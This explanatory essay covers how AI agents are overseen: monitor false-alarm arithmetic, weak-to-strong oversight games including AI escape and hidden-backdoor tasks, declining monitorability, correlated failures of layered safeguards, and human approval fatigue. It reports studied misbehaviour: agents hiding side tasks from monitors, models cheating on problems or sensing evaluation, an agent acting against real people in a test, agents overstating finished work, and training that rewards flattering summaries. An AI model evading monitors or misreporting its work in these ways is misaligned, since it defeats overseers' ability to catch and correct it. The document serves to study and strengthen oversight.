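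## Automated monitors and layered safeguards

When nobody can write rules that block every harmful action in advance, people need to notice harmful actions as an agent takes them. Developers mostly use monitors for this, programs that check an agent's behaviour and raise an alarm or block an action. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI-based monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally. A monitor is a form of control if it can block an action before it takes effect, and a form of oversight if it reviews records afterwards.

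The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, lists four sources of evidence for monitors in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026): an agent's actions, its "chain of thought" (text that a model writes while it works through a task), the messages that agents send one another, and activations (the numbers that a network computes internally). The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

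In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the monitor a description of the agent's task, an instruction about what to look for and a transcript of what the agent did. The monitor returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the run is to deserve a flag. Runs that score above a threshold are flagged, and METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs were flagged. A lower threshold would have caught more misbehaviour but also flagged more innocent runs.

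An alarm can set off an automatic response or, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, a review by a person. Software may block the action, undo it or have the agent try again. Suppose the coding agent meant to speed up the billing page starts copying customer records. If the copying turns out to be harmless, an automatic block does little harm, since somebody can approve the copying an hour later. But if the agent is repairing a payment system during an outage, a mistaken block could do more damage than whatever the monitor was meant to prevent.

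### How many alarms are real

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of all actions that are harmful, D is the detection rate (the share of harmful actions that set off an alarm) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that set one off).

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, so p is 0.00001. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a total of about 1,010 alarms. If a person spends five minutes on each, review takes about 84 hours a day, which is a full day's work for ten or eleven people. Only about one in a hundred of the alarms they review will be real, so they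 may well stop looking carefully.

Raising the detection rate D to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing the false-alarm rate matters far more. Cutting it to 0.01% would leave about 110 alarms a day, which would take nine hours to review. But the usual way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful actions through. In this example, the monitor already misses one harmful action every two days, or about 180 a year.

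The company could instead pass the alarms to a slower, more thorough monitor before any person sees them. If the second monitor keeps 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 59 alarms a day reach a person, and reviewing them takes five hours. But overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%, because either monitor can now miss a real case.

In a test where half of the actions were harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A developer who reports only that figure reveals little about how the monitor will perform in ordinary use. D and F are more informative, but D is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many harmful actions a monitor has missed. AISI built a monitor to find AI models that cheat in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand, but still treated the monitor's count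 as a lower bound.

### AI models that check AI models

If people read all one million actions at five minutes each, the company would need more than 10,000 full-time readers. Conventional software can search cheaply for forbidden commands, but it cannot judge whether a change to a billing program makes sense for the task. A language model can attempt that judgement in seconds.

Developers often build AI monitors from their own internal models, which raises the question of whether to trust the monitors. For this reason, monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test the companies' claims about their monitors. The evaluators would check, for instance, whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents and whether they would detect a rogue agent.

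A company that upgrades its agents but keeps its old monitor should expect the monitor to catch less. METR gave agents a main task and a smaller side task that the monitor did not know about, and measured how often the side task went unnoticed. It rated each model by its time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Models with longer time horizons did better both as agents and as monitors. When the monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's time horizons helped predict whether the monitor would catch the agent. The test was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR made little effort to get the best performance from the agents or the monitors.

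*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among models trained to exploit loopholes in mathematics problems. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but a monitor with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did little better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch.

A weaker monitor can make up some of the difference. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when given more computing time, and that the extra time helps more when the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought. Special training also helps. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes a 27-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to detect scheming, that outperformed Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already old by 2026, and neither result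 shows how large a gap a specialised monitor can make up for.

### How far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on that gap. They treat supervision as a game between a Guard and an opponent called Houdini, who is usually more capable and tries to get past the Guard. They rate the players with Elo scores, as chess federations do. A Guard with score E_G beats a Houdini with score E_H with probability

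1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal scores, the Guard wins 50% of the time. If Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins about 24% of the time, and at 400 points, about 9%.

Each model has a general score, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. It also has two scores for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, so a 400-point lead in general ability can mean a larger or smaller lead in a particular game. The researchers assume that a game score stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, whatever their general ability. Supervision gets easier as both sides improve if the Guard's line is steeper than Houdini's, and harder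 if it is shallower.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" ran four oversight games and used lines fitted to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposed debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
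| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the one secret killer by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so a 10% success rate there may reflect more skill than 51.7% does in debate.

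The estimates allow for nested supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of only 41%. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that works best for each game under their assumptions. They found that success rates would fall further against still stronger systems.

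A small risk builds up if supervisors have to succeed repeatedly and a single failure is permanent. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that supervisors are still in control drops to one half after about 69 rounds.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to real companies. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% is a projection from the fitted lines, not a result observed between any pair of models. More capable Houdinis were simply more likely to write a program that worked, and were no better at hiding their malicious code. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and they acknowledge that an AI that can act out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in practice.

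Real supervisors also have permissions, logs and backups, which the Guards lacked. But villagers in Mafia know that one of the six players is guilty, whereas the company in the earlier example is looking for one harmful action in 100,000 and gets about 100 false alarms for each one it finds. METR's later test is closer to real work, because its agents did mainly software tasks and its monitors had to keep false alarms to 5%. The test supports the view that relative ability matters, but it doesn't confirm any of the four percentages.

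### Monitoring is becoming harder

In December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings and those reported by others.

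Monitors have been able to read models' reasoning because models needed to write it out to solve hard problems. Models now need to do so less. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best in these tests was about 6 minutes.

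Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the same account. A model may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but the suspicion makes a good test result less reassuring. Developers have also reported declines in monitorability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked fall for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

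AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The institute had set out possible remedies in May, after interviewing 25 experts and identifying more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It judged that existing methods largely worked but relied on features of current models that might not last. It advised developers to preserve those features, measure how exposed they would be if the features disappeared, and invest in newer techniques as a fallback. It also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

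Some future models may reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence for monitors. Monitors would then have to rely more on an agent's actions, and the experts disagreed about whether watching actions, even with the power to block or undo them, would be enough to prevent harm. It often should be enough for ordinary mistakes, since a deleted database is visible whatever the agent was thinking. It is less likely to be enough when a harmful action looks just like a useful one.

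### Layers and shared causes

If one safeguard is unreliable, the obvious answer is to add others. AISI did this after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its control over internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. If the monitor misses a harmful action, the internet restrictions may still block it.

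Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful actions.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause lets 1% of harmful actions through. The other misses, about 9% for each layer, coincide in roughly another 0.07% of cases. In total, about 11 of every 1,000 harmful actions get through instead of one. A fourth and a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 1% would remain.

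Engineers call this common-cause failure. It affects machinery as well as software. In one case, an aircraft crashed because a single pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety.

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If any of three monitors can raise an alarm, and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company in the earlier example could face about 3,000 false alarms a day, which would take 250 hours to review. It could review only actions flagged by at least two monitors, but then a harmful action would go unreviewed whenever two of them missed it.

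### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The aircraft example comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running the versions side by side, and accepting the majority's answer. The expected gain depended on the versions failing independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they did.

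Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each of the 27 versions had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

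Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected for independent programs with the same failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with 99% confidence.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one possible arrangement of three points when checking whether they lay on a straight line. Similar training at one university does not explain this, because the shared mistakes that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced programmer of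 real-time systems also made several mistakes that appeared in other programs.

Knight and Leveson's result applied to one small program. They said it meant that using multiple versions may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that multiple versions never work.

Critics objected that students were not a realistic sample of programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggested that the missile program may also have been close to a worst case for independence, because it combined many conditions in a way that hides internal errors on most inputs and reveals them on the same few.

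Bishop also describes a theory, first published in 1985, that separate teams fail together because some cases are harder than others. For example, two monitors might each miss 10% of harmful actions on average. Half of the actions are easy to spot, and each monitor misses 2% of those. The other half are hard, and each misses 18%. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both monitors miss the same action (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 of the time, or 1.64%, instead of the 1% given by multiplying the averages.

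A later refinement of the theory gives a more encouraging result when the actions that are hard for one monitor are easy for the other. For any given action, one monitor then has a 2% chance of missing it and the other an 18% chance, so both miss it only 0.36% of the time (0.02 × 0.18). That is lower than if the difficulty of an action for one monitor were unrelated to its difficulty for the other. Two mediocre monitors with different weaknesses can therefore catch more than two good monitors with the same weakness.

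### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Most AI monitors are language models, which developers train in similar ways on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. One dataset held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In another dataset the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

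Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option will attract both people and models. The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often two monitors would both miss an attack. A monitor that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" can miss an attack in only one way, so two such monitors that miss the same attack always make the same mistake.

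*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. It builds on a simpler measure, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match by chance on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so the simpler measure gives 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected by chance. The new measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is.

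Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability increased. When they had models judge one another's answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for real differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct.

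Both studies used tests of knowledge and reasoning, and no comparable study has measured how often different monitors miss the same harmful action. The tenth in the three-layer example is therefore only an illustration, and the true share could be much larger or smaller. Still, the results are worrying for anyone who plans to use the best available model as the agent and the next best as its monitor, because those two are likely to share more mistakes than an average pair.

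### When imperfect layers are worth having

Even with the shared cause, the three layers in the example cut misses from 10% to 1.1%. Redundancy also reduced failures in software experiments. Bishop reports that in a NASA experiment, groups of three versions failed on average four times less often than single versions. In a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and more testing, the average improvement was about 13-fold, or 58-fold counting errors that the voting system corrected. The gain depended on how many faults the versions shared, and about a tenth of the groups in the NASA experiment improved by 20% or less.

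Layers of safeguards work best when they differ in kind. Nuclear plants use shutdown rods, boron-treated water and concrete containment, which share few ways of failing. For an AI agent, a company could combine a language model that monitors transcripts with a permission system that blocks access to customer records. The permission system cannot share the language model's weaknesses in judging the agent's intentions, because it does not judge them. A second language model from another company adds less protection, but it still helps if its weaknesses differ from the first model's.

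Redundant programs are also safer if a disagreement between them triggers a safe action. Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. This arrangement is dangerous only when both programs make the same error at the same time. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 90% chance of containing no faults, a pair like this has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for three versions that vote. An AI agent can use the same method when pausing is harmless, as it usually is when editing documents.

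A company also has to test the layers together, since separate tests cannot show how often they fail at the same time. If it runs 3,000 realistic test attacks and none gets past all the layers, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar attacks would. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million would, it would need to run three million without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

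Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment again with writing many versions from the same specification. A company could build a dozen monitors for the former price of one. But in the early experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was the main source of shared faults, and in one experiment every fault in the final programs came from gaps or ambiguities in it. A dozen monitors that work from the same written description of harm are likely to miss whatever that description leaves out.

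## What a human supervisor can notice and correct

A monitor's alarm often goes to a person, who has to decide whether it is real. Many AI agents also ask their users for permission before they run a command or delete a file. Both rely on someone to recognise a harmful action and stop it. A person can sometimes catch a mistake that several similar language models miss. But people get tired, get bored and lose skills they don't use, and supervising an agent may cause all three.

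### Knowledge, power, self-control and will

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for an effective supervisor. Causal power is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its consequences. Epistemic access is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, which exhaustion or drink can prevent. Fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort. A supervisor who lacks any of the four is ineffective, although some settings demand more knowledge or power than others.

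Suppose a manager asks a coding agent to speed up the billing page, and one line it changes will charge some customers twice. If she can't tell that the line will do this, she will approve it, even though she is alert, cares about her customers, and can stop the agent at any moment.

Passi and Singh divide the requirements differently. In their version, a supervisor must know what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. Knowledge and observation are both kinds of epistemic access, but a supervisor can have one without the other. An experienced engineer may know that agents often declare unfinished work complete but have no record of what a particular agent did, while a newcomer with the full record may not know what to look for.

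The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh examined put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. They did so partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but the button is little help to users who cannot tell when to press it.

People's willingness to supervise also depends on the work they are given. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants wanted a clearer role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, and a chance to contribute something of their own. The workshops did not test whether providing these things helps supervisors catch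 more errors.

### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well AI agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds first, then averages across the flies.

The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the margin of error the researchers had set, so it appeared to have passed. But when the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

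An agent's method matters even when its answer is right, because the answer may be right by luck. Suppose five flies move at 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 millimetres per second, and an agent measures one fly and reports its speed as the average. If it picks the third fly, its answer of 14 is exactly right. If it picks the fifth fly next time, its answer is 43% too high. A supervisor who checked only the first result would have had no reason to distrust the second.

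Checking an agent's steps takes much longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Unlike most users, the biologists had also chosen the task, knew roughly what the answer should be and had an agreed method for reaching it. A manager who asks for a faster billing page usually has none of these advantages.

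### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist, explains why automating a job can make the human's part harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents.

Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over, but the machine now does the work that used to give them that practice. They also need to know what state the system is in. People who run a process by hand learn this as they go, whereas someone who only watches has to work it out in a hurry. Because the machine handles ordinary problems, those that reach the operator tend to be unusual, so as the machine becomes more reliable, the operator gets less practice and is left with harder problems.

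For example, an operator who deals with one fault a week gets about 50 chances a year to practise. If automation handles 99% of the faults, the operator gets one chance every two years. The plant may still be much safer than before, since handling those faults no longer depends on anybody's skill. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt that the operator is a reliable backup, but it doesn't settle whether the automation was worth having.

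Mitchell and colleagues add that some users of AI agents may never learn the skill. The operators Bainbridge described had run their plants by hand before automation, but a programmer who has worked with agents from the start may have little experience of programming without them.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The clearest sign that working with AI can erode a skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

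Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI came in, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. Budzyń and colleagues found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous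 kind.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no statistically significant differences. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but showed no clear gain or loss in skill after its removal.

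The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore come from a habit of attention that fades when doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps.

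The doctors in both groups carried out the examinations themselves while the software gave hints, so the studies are only indirect evidence about people who supervise an agent that does the whole job. Those people get even less practice, which is some reason to expect a larger effect, but nobody has yet measured it in the same way.

### Trust, boredom and habit

A skilled supervisor can still miss a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This bias can affect even a single decision by someone who is rested and paying attention. If a coding agent reports that a slow function is safe to remove, the supervisor may look for reasons to agree and give too little weight to a code comment that warns against removing it. Seeing the agent's answer first makes this worse, because people tend to anchor on it.

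A supervisor who watches a system that almost never fails gradually becomes less vigilant while waiting for an error, even if the system makes no suggestions. Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to supervise than an unreliable one.

Approval fatigue comes from being asked too often. A user who has approved 80 harmless commands in a morning is likely to approve the next one without reading it, even if they don't particularly trust the agent, because they are busy and approving has become a habit.

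A remedy for one oversight problem can worsen another. Asking supervisors to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's may reduce automation bias, but doing so for every command would worsen approval fatigue. Fewer approval requests would reduce fatigue but leave supervisors with longer stretches in which nothing happens.

### When better advice makes people check less

Relying on a machine can also be a sensible way to save effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions as a result. A recruiter can either follow the AI's advice or spend effort, valued at C, to examine the candidate and be certain of the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the AI has a probability e of being wrong, following its advice is worth 1 − e on average, while examining the candidate is worth 1 − C. The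 recruiter therefore examines the candidate only when e is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the recruiter checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. With a better AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiter stops checking, and 5% of the decisions are wrong. Only a perfect AI brings the errors back to zero. The better AI saves the recruiter effort, but the employer gets more mistakes. Real checking is never perfect, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model exaggerates for simplicity.

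Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematics. The candidates' details came from an international survey that had measured their mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgments against it. Each recruiter was randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and knew which. Those with higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

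More experienced recruiters drove these effects. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was perfect, because any departure from its advice was then a mistake. Supervisors can therefore make results worse by intervening.

Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random, the experiment is good evidence that the quality of advice changes how hard people check. It is weaker evidence that they lose skill. 44 résumés are too few to establish a lasting loss, although Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's claim that the recruiters with good AI became "less skilled in their own judgment". A résumé is also short and fully visible, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user never sees.

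The experiment is not a reason to choose a worse agent, because a better agent can let fewer harmful errors through even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of them. If an agent makes 100 harmful errors and its alert supervisor catches 60%, 40 get through. If a better agent makes 10 and its drowsy supervisor catches 20%, 8 get through.

### How people respond to an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has provided the most data on how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. To find out how closely users read the requests, Anthropic needed some that it knew were dangerous.

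One study hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of the difference could arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

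The results also show that a typical human reviewer adds little to the automated check. The check caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943. If people and software had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands the check missed.

These results warrant caution because the testers were working on somebody else's project, where a disaster would not have hurt them, and because Anthropic was using them to justify asking its customers for fewer approvals. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a long series of small approvals, but we can't infer from it how a specialist would respond to one important request a day.

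Anthropic's usage data suggest that how often people object depends on what they are asked to approve. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and there are fewer of them. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another design, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

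According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study of its users, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each action (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop). Interruptions show that users notice some problems, but the records cannot show how many they miss.

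### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

Programmers who closely review an agent's code may pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked them about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files, changing live systems and running destructive commands. They found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

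An agent can do damage that doesn't show up in the code it writes. For example, it could read a file of passwords and send it to an outside service while fixing a bug, and the finished fix may still be correct.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

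Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom used more of the safeguards that could make up for skipped reviews, such as running the agent in a sandbox. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, its sample does not represent all developers, and it cannot show that awareness of the problems causes carelessness. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear more about the problems and have less time for each request.

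Some requests for approval are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval fails, but they show that closer attention from the user would not always have prevented the damage.

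### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce one another and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more text than anyone can read, repeatedly ask for approval, and take over tasks that would have maintained people's skills. The researchers argue that current designs make effective supervision less likely, even as companies and laws rely on it more.

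They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, including whether users approve an output. A tired user is more likely to approve a short, confident summary than a detailed one that mentions doubts. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries, in which the next user will find less to question. This happens whenever developers treat approval as a substitute for careful judgement, even if they don't intend it, so it is another case of Goodhart's law.

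Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. The colonoscopy studies give mixed support for a loss of skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential risk. They infer it from models' known tendency to flatter users and have not observed the full loop in a deployed agent.

They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough when the agents keep changing. This is plausible, but experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which suggests that at least some adaptation takes place.

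Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that explanations take effort to read, can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Better logs also don't help a supervisor who is tired after six hours of approving requests.

### Pauses, planted errors and fewer questions

Both the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them can help people supervise those agents. Developers can add pauses at important moments, for example to ask what evidence would change the user's mind. They can have users record their own decision before they see the agent's, group related changes into one review, and let software check whatever requires no judgement. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also assign supervision to someone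 who does not benefit from approving the output, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve.

One of the most useful suggestions is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. If a reviewer catches 5 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 25%, which ordinary use would not reveal. The organisation can then change the reviewer's hours or stop counting that review as a safeguard. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

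Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) start from the whole organisation instead of the individual user in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge human oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the number of approvals is not evidence that it works. They distinguish the task from its supervision, and divide the supervision into layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist corrects a single report in real time. A developer looks at results over several weeks and notices that the AI is getting worse. A compliance officer can require the hospital to have the AI retrained.

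The slower layers avoid some of the radiologist's difficulties. A developer with a month of results has time to think and can see a pattern that no single scan shows. But the developer can see it only after some patients have received a wrong report, so these layers mostly protect later patients.

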